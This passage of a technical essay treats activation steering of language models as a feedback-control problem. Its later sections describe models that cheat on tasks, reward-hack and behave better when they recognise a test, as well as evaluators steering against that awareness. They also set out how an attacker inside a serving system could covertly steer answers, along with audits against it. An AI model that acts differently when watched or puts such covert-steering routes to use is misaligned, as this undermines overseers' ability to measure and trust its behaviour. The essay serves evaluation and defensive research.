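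*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this by setting the steering strength according to how far an input lies within the usual distribution of activations. Such a schedule works only as well as its variable predicts the model's response to steering. In the study that proposed the cylindrical representation hypothesis, prompts with similar ideal directions did not need similar strengths, so similarity of direction would be a poor scheduling variable.

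Adaptive control in the strict sense replaces the table with a second feedback loop. The inner loop adjusts the push, and the outer loop adjusts the controller's parameters. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) cites a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and improves it by changing its parameters. Not everyone defines adaptive control this narrowly, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1995) also covers gain scheduling.

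There are two main designs. A self-tuning regulator describes the system with an equation whose coefficients are unknown. After each measurement it updates its estimates of the coefficients, then chooses its control law as if the estimates were correct. In model-reference control, the designer instead specifies how the output should respond, for instance that a text should reach the desired tone within three sentences. The controller then adjusts its parameters to reduce the gap e between the actual and the specified response. The oldest version, the MIT rule, is

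dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a controller parameter and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The derivative ∂e/∂θ shows which way changing θ would move the error, and the rule adjusts θ to reduce the error.

A self-tuning controller for steering might resemble one of several controllers tested on simulated neurons in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026). The neuron controller uses light to control the firing rate. It keeps an equation learned beforehand and updates only g, a number that scales the combined effect of the current light command and the four before it. After every step, it compares its prediction with the actual firing rate and corrects g.

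| Method | What changes during use | Control term |
|---|---|---|
| PID Steering, when added as vectors | Nothing | Open loop |
| Decaying strength | The strength, by a timetable | Open loop |
| Activation-LQR, CLABS, CTRL-STEER with PID | The push, from a measurement | Feedback with fixed gains |
| In-Distribution Steering | The strength, from the input's position | Close to gain scheduling |
| Simulated neurons with an estimated g | The push and the estimated response | Adaptive control |

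None of the steering methods in the table estimates during generation how strongly the model responds to steering. The trained version of CTRL-STEER doesn't either, since it learns its rule in advance.

### Two integrators with opposed setpoints

Even a perfect estimate of the response doesn't resolve a conflict between two setpoints. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers and doesn't describe any real model. Let x be how strongly the text expresses a steered concept. The experimenter's controller has a setpoint of 1, and the model's own loop has a setpoint of 0. Both use integral action, so at each token each adds a fraction of its error to its push:

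A(t+1) = A(t) + 0.02[1 − x(t)]

M(t+1) = M(t) + 0.01[0 − x(t)]

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1[A(t) + M(t)]

A is the experimenter's push and M is the model's, which becomes negative. Their sum changes by 0.02 − 0.03x at each token, so it stops changing when x reaches 2/3. The loop is stable, so x settles there. But A keeps rising by about 0.0067 per token, and M keeps falling by the same amount. After 1,000 tokens, A is 7.1 and M is −6.4, whereas a constant push of 0.67 would produce the same level if the model didn't correct itself.

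Åström and Murray's proof that integral action leaves no error assumes that the controller's output settles. Neither output settles here, so a remaining error doesn't contradict the proof.

The growth ends when one of the pushes reaches its limit. The experimenter's limit is the strength at which the text becomes incoherent. If that strength is 3, A reaches it after about 380 tokens. M keeps falling, so x drops below 0.1 about 180 tokens later and eventually returns to 0. If instead M can't fall below −1, x rises to 1 and A settles at 2. The final value of x therefore depends on the limits, although the gains set its temporary level of 2/3.

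An experimenter who records only x would see a steady, partly successful controller for hundreds of tokens. Recording the steering strength too would show the conflict, because the strength keeps rising while x stays level.

The table shows the strength that the same controller needs against other kinds of correction.

| Model's own correction | Level reached | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
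| Leaky sum that loses 1% per token | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional (k = 0.3) | 1 | 4 |
| Full integral action | 2/3 | Rises without end |

There is no evidence that language models have full integral action, so the last row is a worst case. But proportional correction alone quadruples the steering strength needed. With the strength limited to 3, x would stop at 0.75.

### What the controller has to measure

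The sensor should measure the text, and the added vector shouldn't directly change the sensor's reading. Otherwise, the controller can reach its setpoint by shifting the reading without changing the text. Activation-LQR has this weakness because it steers at every layer, so the reading at each layer includes the steering applied at the layers below. A probe below the steered layer avoids the problem because the vector can affect it only through the generated words. Eshraghi and colleagues also avoid it by reading the steered layer just before they add the vector.

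A separate model could also grade each finished sentence, which is slower but measures more directly what the experimenter cares about. Whichever method is used, a single reading may not be enough. Babu and colleagues point out that a robot arm's speed, unlike its height, can't be computed from one observation. One word also rarely shows whether a text is drifting off topic, so the controller should average its readings over a sentence or more.

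The setpoint also has to be one the text can reach while still answering the question. An explanation of how to organise a closet can mention spice jars, but it can't be entirely about cooking. If the setpoint requires that, the integral term will keep raising the steering strength for as long as the model tries to answer. The setpoint should apply to a whole passage rather than to each word, because words like "the" and "of" can't express a concept.

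### Limits, test pushes and delay

The steering strength needs an upper limit, calibrated for the vector and the steered tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the usual choice of strength as ad hoc. Eshraghi and colleagues use the largest strength that keeps the text fluent on a set of calibration examples. They also limit how far the steered activation can extend along the vector.

Within that limit, the effect should increase smoothly with the setting that the controller adjusts. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that the scaling factor of its method worked almost like an on/off switch. A controller would therefore gain almost nothing by continuing to raise it. Steering more layers gradually increased the change in the model's activity, so the method controls the number of layers instead.

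Once the steering strength reaches its limit, the integral term has to stop growing. Åström and Murray do this by feeding the integrator the difference between the requested and applied control signals. In their simulation of a car on a steep hill, this removes the large overshoot. In steering, it would keep the controller from staying at full strength long after the text had reached its target. It wouldn't limit any running sum of errors the model keeps internally.

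To estimate the response, the controller also has to vary the push independently of the error. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, show why with a simple system:

y(t) = ay(t−1) + bu(t−1) + noise

Suppose the push always follows the rule u = −0.5y. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, each reading is 0.85 times the one before, apart from noise. But a = 0.95 and b = 0.2 give the same readings, so no amount of data from this loop is enough to identify the right pair. A steering controller with one fixed rule therefore can't distinguish a text that responds weakly from one that responds twice as strongly but is more persistent.

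Small random changes in steering strength would separate these cases. The random draw that CLABS already makes at each token could serve this purpose, but only while its steering probability is between 0 and 1. Åström and Murray describe a related method that commercial PID controllers often use to tune themselves. The controllers switch their output back and forth, measure the resulting oscillation and calculate their gains from it. An experimenter could try tuning a steering controller this way on sample prompts before using it.

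However, too much probing with test pushes disturbs the output that the controller is supposed to hold steady, while too little leaves the controller with poor estimates. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this problem to Feldbaum's 1960 work on dual control. In generated text, a test push can add odd words that stay in the context.

The controller also has to allow for delay, because a push changes the next token's probabilities immediately but may take a sentence or two to affect the topic. If the model's correction is left out of the example above, an integral gain of 0.02 keeps the loop stable even when each reading is 69 tokens old. With a gain of 0.1, the loop becomes unstable once readings are more than 10 tokens old.

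Åström and Murray give a simple rule for the gain of an integral controller:

gain = 1/(2P(0)T)

P(0) is the lasting effect of one unit of push, and T is the average response time, including delay. Here P(0) is 1 and the text takes about 10 tokens to respond, so the rule gives a gain of 0.05. A further delay of 20 tokens reduces the gain to about 0.017.

### A possible adaptive scheme

The scheme below is a proposal, not a tested method. It adjusts the strength once per sentence and uses the response equation from CLABS, with a variable strength α in place of the on/off decision:

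s(n+1) = φs(n) + c + gα(n) + noise

Here s(n) is the score of sentence n, φ is the share of the score that carries over, c is a constant for the text's natural level, and g is the response to one unit of strength.

1. Before use, steer sample prompts at varied strengths. Estimate φ, c and a starting value for g, and find the highest strength at which the text stays coherent.
2. Score each finished sentence with a sensor that the vector doesn't affect directly. Check coherence separately.
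3. Compare the score with the prediction and update the estimate of g.
4. Calculate the next strength from the remaining error and the new estimate, and keep it within the limit.
5. Add a small random amount to the strength, again within the limit, so that the next reading carries information about g.
6. If the text loses coherence, the estimate of g approaches zero or changes sign, or the strength keeps rising with no change in the score, stop adjusting and reduce the strength.

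For step 3, recursive least squares updates the estimate from each new reading without reprocessing the old ones. *Sample-Efficient Online Control Policy Learning with Real-Time Recursive Model Updates* (2025) gives the formulas for any number of coefficients. With one coefficient and gradual forgetting of old data, they become

K = Pα/(λ + Pα²)

new g = old g + K × (score − predicted score)

new P = (1 − Kα)P/λ

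P represents the uncertainty about g, and λ is slightly below 1 so that older readings count for less. Suppose the estimate of g is 0.10, the strength is 2, P is 1 and λ is 0.98. If the score is 0.08 lower than predicted, K is 0.40 and the estimate falls to 0.068, close to the 0.06 that would have predicted the latest score exactly.

For step 4, the lasting effect of one unit of strength is g/(1 − φ), so a cautious rule is

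new α = old α + 0.3(1 − φ)(s* − s)/g

With φ = 0.5 and g = 0.1, each unit of strength eventually raises the score by 0.2. If the score is 0.6 below the setpoint s*, closing the gap takes 3 more units, and the rule adds 0.9 of them immediately. If g were 0.05, it would add 1.8. The rule starts from the last strength it chose, which is already within the limit, so it has no separate running total that could keep growing.

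If the model's self-correction is proportional, the scheme doesn't need to describe it separately. Calibration on prompts that provoke correction would give a lower φ, and the controller would use more strength. If the model's correction has integral action instead, the effect would fade while the steering continued. The controller would then keep raising the strength, and the check in step 6 should stop it.

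### How the scheme could fail

Adaptive controllers have failed badly. Bernhardsson and Åström write that engineers tested early adaptive flight controllers without analysing them first, and some flight tests ended in disaster. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the MIT rule can become unstable if the delay between measuring an error and adjusting the parameters is long enough. Later designs had proofs of stability, but they could still fail when disturbances or unmodelled parts of the system violated the proofs' assumptions.

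The proposed scheme has the same weakness. With φ = 0.5 and immediate scores, the loop becomes unstable only if the true response is more than 20 times the estimate. If each score arrives one sentence late, a factor of 3.3 is enough. The text would then swing between too much of the concept and too little.

Such an error is quite possible because a single answer contains few sentences. Suppose the random changes in strength are plus or minus 1 and the scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 20 sentences, the standard error of g is 0.3/√20, or about 0.067. If the true g is 0.1, there is about a 15% chance that the estimate will fall below 0.03, which is low enough to destabilise the delayed loop. Starting with a value of g estimated from other prompts would reduce this risk, but only if the model responds to steering similarly on those prompts.

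Measuring every token would provide more data, but the measurements would probably come from a probe of the model's activity. A probe can miss the behaviour that matters, as the vector that Skifstad and colleagues used against refusal seems to have done. The estimate of g wouldn't reveal this, because the probe could still respond reliably to the push. The experimenter could have a separate model grade some of the text and stop the controller if the grades and the probe's readings diverge.

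Restarts create a different problem because the response may change within a sentence. In the simulated-neuron experiment, λ = 0.98 gives the estimate a memory of about 50 readings, which is longer than most answers if each reading covers a sentence. With a lower λ, the estimate would adapt faster but be noisier.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a method for handling sudden changes in a system. It keeps several models of the system and switches to the one with the smallest prediction error. A steering program could keep one estimate of g for text that continues a digression and another for text after a restart. Frequent switching can be risky, though. Bernhardsson and Åström give an example of a gain-scheduled system that is stable at every fixed value of its scheduling variable but becomes unstable when that variable oscillates.

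An adaptive controller can work even when its equation is inaccurate. Bernhardsson and Åström show that, in a simple case, a self-tuning regulator based on the wrong equation still reaches the control law that minimizes variation in output, if its estimates settle. However, the system in that case has a constant linear response, unlike a language model that abruptly restarts its answer.

### Alternatives to stronger steering

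Changing the prompt may remove the conflict, because the model's setpoint probably comes from the prompt. If the user asks for cooking examples in advice about closets, mentioning cooking is no longer a mistake. In the example with two integrators, this would move the model's setpoint from 0 to 1. Both pushes would then settle, with A at 2/3 and M at 1/3, so the experimenter would need less strength than if the model didn't help.

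Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Eshraghi and colleagues found that two steering methods, CFP and CLABS, changed the text more than a carefully worded instruction did, except when the methods could steer only a few tokens. In their test of reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, the instruction barely affected fluency, raising perplexity from 23.0 to 23.5. But the two judges preferred the prompted answers to ordinary ones only 42% and 46% of the time, while both preferred the answers from CLABS on half the tokens 56% of the time. These were base models, however, and instructions might work better in the larger chat models that correct themselves.

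Changing the weights could alter the model's setpoint, or how it responds to its own mistakes, on every prompt. The Gemma model's developers retrained it to resume refusing after a partly harmful opening, which suggests that training can do this. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as more specific, efficient and reversible than most ways of adapting a model, though often with weaker guarantees about its overall behaviour. Retraining therefore makes more sense for a permanent change than for an experiment on one concept.

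The experimenter can also choose a less ambitious goal, or one that the model doesn't oppose, such as honesty. In the earlier threshold example, a push too weak to trigger a restart had a larger average effect than a stronger one. Raising the stronger push from 1 to 3 leaves the average x at 0.29, because restarts then come every three steps instead of every eight. If recovery in Llama-3.3-70B works like this, as the visible restarts suggest, a controller that responds to each restart by pushing harder would cause more restarts without increasing the average effect. A weaker constant push could then have a larger effect.

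## Consequences for oversight tools and for attackers

Whether a model can undo steering matters to safety evaluators because they use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Many models have this ability, and some behave better when they recognise a test, so evaluators suppress it to see how the model acts in ordinary use. If the model undoes the steering and recognises the test again, they could end up measuring its test behaviour instead.

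Newer models make this more pressing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often Claude models cheated on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the rate from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the earlier Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

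According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's published report on its tests of the model, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Steering is one way to get such an estimate.

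### Steering against evaluation awareness

The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some of the steering directions were evaluation-related SAE latents that had become more active over the later stages of training. Others came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario real and one that called it fiction. Steering made the model say less often that it was being tested, and sometimes made misaligned answers more common.

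The 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The steering only partly suppressed the awareness, which would lower the figure, but the vector may also have raised it by disturbing other things, such as the model's caution.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6 and found smaller effects. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card as reporting "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere. According to the card, the model may be more willing to take part in misuse than the ordinary tests suggest, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, the same suspicion would also protect the model in ordinary use, and removing it would create a weakness that real users would never encounter.

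Steering also reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested much more than it reduced the awareness of testing that researchers could detect inside the model. This gap could arise without any recovery from steering, because a vector can suppress the words for a belief and leave most of the belief in place, much as Vitenko's vector removed "Wait" and "Hmm" from a model's reasoning. An evaluator who read only the text would overestimate how well the steering had worked.

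Nobody knows in advance how a commercial model will behave in evaluations and in deployment, so Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a model whose behaviour in each setting they had chosen. They first trained it on documents which said that it used Python type hints, optional labels in computer code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Then they rewarded it for doing so. The model wrote type hints more often in evaluations, and steering made it write code in an evaluation as it would in deployment.

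They built the vector from the original model, before this extra training. That matters because an evaluator often can't collect clean examples of a behaviour that a model hides. This is still a favourable case, because type hints are harmless and the model had no incentive to keep the habit.

Results from one model don't carry over easily to another. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering towards or away from test awareness changed safety behaviour substantially, but the effect differed between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested, so for those models a count of such remarks would be near zero with or without steering.

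### Whether the vector changes the right thing

A direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones may reflect only a difference in format. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* checks for this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. The direction scored about 0.99 on new questions with familiar framings. It scored about 0.81 on new framings in matched formats, while random directions, prompt length and format features reached about 0.64. The direction therefore captures more than length or format, but it separates the prompts much less cleanly than 0.99 suggests.

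This control covers detection, but steering needs a separate one. Any sufficiently strong vector disturbs a model, which may then behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests. A rise from 0% to 8% is evidence about evaluation awareness only if random vectors of the same length don't produce a similar rise. Several random vectors are better than one, because some directions disturb a model far more than others.

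Even a well-chosen vector can change related beliefs. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts that differed in whether a program or a person would grade the answer. Steering with it changed the model's behaviour on tests of violence, falsehood, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and Machiavellian traits. If an evaluator steers a model to stop expecting a test, the model may also stop expecting an automatic grader, and the evaluator could be measuring the effect of that second change.

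### How self-correction could mislead the test

McKenzie and colleagues' experiments on obvious digressions don't show how a model would respond to steering against evaluation awareness. That steering produces no digression, because a model that mistakes a test for real work should write sensible text. They name evaluation awareness, honesty and harmful content as the cases that matter most for alignment, and leave them as open questions.

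A commercial model may be able to counteract steering. In Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value. A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recalls that the model often tried to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeeded. This evidence is only an informal recollection, and the steering was again off-topic.

Self-correction can spoil an evaluation when steering at first suppresses the model's awareness of being tested but then loses its effect. Clues that reveal the test, such as an implausible task, stay in the prompt however strong the steering is, and each new step gives the model another chance to notice them. If it writes "this looks like a test", that remark becomes part of its input and may keep it aware of the test from then on.

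Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 20 steps and a model misbehaves in 5% of them when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If steering suppresses that suspicion throughout, 64% of transcripts contain at least one misdeed. If it works only for the first four steps, 19% do. A model that misbehaved in just 1% of steps under fully effective steering would give 18%, so the evaluator can't distinguish a fairly dangerous model that regains its suspicion from a much safer one that doesn't. The problem is worse if the opportunity to misbehave comes late. If the model's only opportunity were a stolen password it found at step 15, it would already suspect a test and behave perfectly in every run.

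The model might also behave well because it detected the steering. Hardly anyone steers a model outside an experiment, so signs of interference are evidence of a test, and steering against evaluation awareness could cause it. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected an injected concept before the concept had affected its text, although the prompt had told it that someone might inject one. A model that detects steering could become more careful because something seems wrong, even if the vector still fully suppresses its awareness of being tested.

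Text feedback can also reinforce the effect of steering. If steering causes a misdeed at step 2, the model may continue to misbehave because its own earlier text now contains a misdeed. The later misdeeds then give the evaluator little evidence beyond the first. The type-hint model could well do this too, since a program that begins without type hints makes a language model more likely to leave them out of the rest.

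### Checks for a steered evaluation

Most of these problems come from giving a whole transcript one score. An evaluator should divide the transcript into stretches of equal length and record, for each, whether the model misbehaved, whether it mentioned a test, and the reading from an internal probe. Like a steering controller's sensor, the probe should sit below the steered layer, although the lower layers may not yet represent the situation as a test.

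The table gives the patterns to expect if the model misbehaves in ordinary use but not in tests it recognises.

| | Steering works throughout | Steering fades | Model notices the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Similar in every stretch | Mostly early | Rare in every stretch |
| Signs of test awareness | Few | Few at first, then more | Many from early on |
| Stronger push | More misbehaviour, until the text degrades | Fading takes longer | More awareness, less misbehaviour |
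| Random vectors of equal length | Little effect | Little effect | May also raise awareness |
| Strength a controller needs | Levels off | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, or reaches its limit |

A model that is simply well behaved would also show little misbehaviour in every stretch, so behaviour alone isn't enough to tell it apart from the case in the last column. The well-behaved model would show fewer signs of awareness.

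Comparing early and late stretches is fair only if the task gives the model similar opportunities to misbehave in each. Where it doesn't, the evaluator can run the task in several orders or begin steering at different points. The evaluator needs about 200 transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of misbehavior from 8% in early stretches to 2% in late ones, which is feasible for short tasks but expensive for long ones.

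Evaluators should test steering strengths ranging from no visible effect to broken text, using the same scale in every model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which covers six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, rescales the steering vector to the average length of the model's activations, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector a tenth of that length in any model. If misbehaviour rises with strength and then falls while the text still reads well, the evaluator should suspect that the model has begun to notice the steering.

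An evaluator can use a feedback controller as another check, even if they don't otherwise want adaptive steering. The controller holds the probe's reading at the level found in ordinary conversations, and the evaluator logs the steering strength this requires. If the strength keeps climbing while the reading stays level, as in the example with two integrators, that suggests something is counteracting the steering. The evaluator can't tell from the log whether the cause is the model's response to its own text or only accumulating clues in the task, such as a series of fake-looking files.

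Unsteered continuations help to separate these explanations. As in the prefilling control, the evaluator cuts steered transcripts at several points and lets the unsteered model continue them. For comparison, the evaluator also continues them from the same points with steering on, and again has to include every transcript that reaches the cut. If the unsteered model carries on misbehaving, the text alone is enough to sustain the behaviour. If it stops and remarks that this looks like a test, the text still contains clues, and steering was suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

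All of these checks would also be worth running on the type-hint model. Type hints appear in every function, so an evaluator could check throughout a long program whether they return while the steering continues. Hua and colleagues deliberately trained this behaviour into the model, so its return would have few explanations other than the steering losing its effect.

Changing the test may be easier than changing the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that evaluation awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is, and that removing metacognitive instructions from the system prompt eliminates it even in capable models. Those instructions ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, so they resemble the self-monitoring instruction that made restarts more common in Llama-3.3-70B. A better task involves no steering for the model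 to notice or resist. If a more plausible test and a steered test give similar results, each result is more credible.

If the range of usable strengths narrows in larger models, as the Gemma 3 test suggests, evaluators may need better vectors. Safety would then depend on continually finding them, which *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* considers worse than having a method that works. It does grant that steering against a vague inference, such as whether this is a test, may do less harm than steering against a well-known fact.

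### Internal monitors as sensors

An evaluator who can't trust a model's text needs another way to find out what the model is registering. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools for this, partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

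*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the new tools, which puts a model's internal activity into words. The researchers train two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

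Such a tool could serve as the sensor in several of the checks above. One advantage over steering is that it reads activations without changing them, so the model has no intervention to detect or correct.

The tool's descriptions may be inaccurate because its training rewards reconstruction, and a description can help rebuild an activation without being true in every detail. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues say that the process doesn't explicitly reward faithful or even readable explanations, although they find that the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. A steering vector can also move activations outside the range on which the tool was trained, so its descriptions may be least reliable when an evaluator steers.

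Both halves of the tool begin as copies of the model they describe, so they may also share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar worry about graders. When most evaluators are from the same family as the model under test, their agreement may come from shared assumptions.

Anthropic already uses readings of its models' internal activity on a large scale. *Section 4b*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts from training and looked for SAE latents linked to deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activity into text now underlie monitors used in production but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring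 techniques across the field as new and their limits as poorly understood.

How reliable a monitor must be depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal stretches. If 1 stretch in 100 is a real problem, 10,000 stretches produce 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. A team of reviewers could handle that, but a controller that steered after every alarm would disturb 495 normal stretches to correct 90 bad ones, and each unnecessary intervention could create oddities that make a model suspicious. For now, monitors of this quality suit human review better than automatic steering.

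### What an attacker needs

Someone who only sends messages to a chatbot can't add a vector to its residual stream, because they can change the model's input but can't reach its activations. An attacker needs either the weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, or control over some of the computers or programs that run the model for its users. An insider or an intruder might have such control.

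In the second case, steering is attractive because it leaves the weights and the user's prompt unchanged, so an inspector who examines only those will find nothing wrong.

A model can't be relied on to correct harmful steering and leave beneficial steering alone. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, it "has no way to distinguish beneficial from adversarial perturbations". An attacker's vector that suppresses caution and an overseer's vector that suppresses evaluation awareness are both additions to the residual stream. Any correction would respond to the vector's effect on the text, and a clumsy protective vector may cause more obvious mistakes than a subtle harmful one.

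The symmetry isn't complete, because a model can refuse to continue after it has written harmful text. The version of Gemma2-9B that its developers had trained to resume refusing was much harder to steer towards harmful answers than the ordinary version, perhaps because harmful text is recognisable whoever caused it. A better steering vector overcame part of this protection. Such training would protect much less against steering whose results look harmless, such as a slight bias in the model's advice.

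Feedback also makes steering more effective for anyone who controls it, including attackers. A controller that keeps toxicity low would keep it high just as well if given the opposite setpoint, and any improvement that helps it protect users, such as adjusting to prompts that respond weakly, would also help an attacker harm them. *Noise Out, Bias In* reports that an attacker inside the serving system could bias a diffusion language model's answers much more with feedback than with constant steering, and it calls for audits that cover the serving system as well as the weights.

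### Resistance as a defence

The measured recovery rates are too low for a model's own resistance to protect it. Even with the self-monitoring instruction, Llama-3.3-70B visibly recovered in only 14.8% of steered answers. If an attacker generated two answers at that rate, the model would recover in both only about 2% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. A model could resist steering towards a plausible lie less than steering towards an obvious digression, or more if it has been strongly trained against lying, but we can't tell which from McKenzie and colleagues' data.

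Another weakness of the instruction as a safeguard is that whoever controls the serving system can probably remove it. McKenzie and colleagues mention that a prompt could also suppress self-correction where steering is desirable, and an attacker could use one in the same way.

Training a model under steering could make it more resistant to steering, as JacoDuToit's small experiment suggests. But hardening a model this way would also make it harder for evaluators to steer, including when they want to reduce evaluation awareness. Keeping an unhardened copy for tests would only partly help, because evaluators would then be studying a model that nobody uses. A developer who relies on steered evaluations therefore has good reason to be careful about this kind of training.

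Securing the serving system avoids the conflict because it keeps attackers out without removing the access evaluators need. The usual measures are to limit who can change the code that runs the model, require a second person to approve each change, and check that the running code matches the approved version. Tools that can alter activations need extra care, so the system should log each use, including the vector and its strength.

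An audit can also look for steering in the answers themselves. The auditor keeps a clean copy of the model and calculates the probability that the copy assigns to each token in a random sample of real answers. Unsteered answers should be about as probable as the clean copy's own text, whereas steered ones should contain words it would rarely generate. In Vitenko's comparison of steered and unsteered runs, the difference was large right after a steered paragraph break.

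Vitenko used a very strong vector. Weaker steering would leave a much fainter trace, and the auditor would have to combine many answers to find it. An attacker might also steer only a few requests. If 1% of answers are steered, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one, but if the attacker targets a single customer, a sample of that size will probably miss the steered answers. The auditor also has to draw the sample from real traffic, because an attacker could recognise a standard set of test prompts and not steer the answers to them.

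None of this applies to open-weight models that people run on their own machines, because the attacker controls the serving system and can retrain the model to remove any resistance its developers built in.
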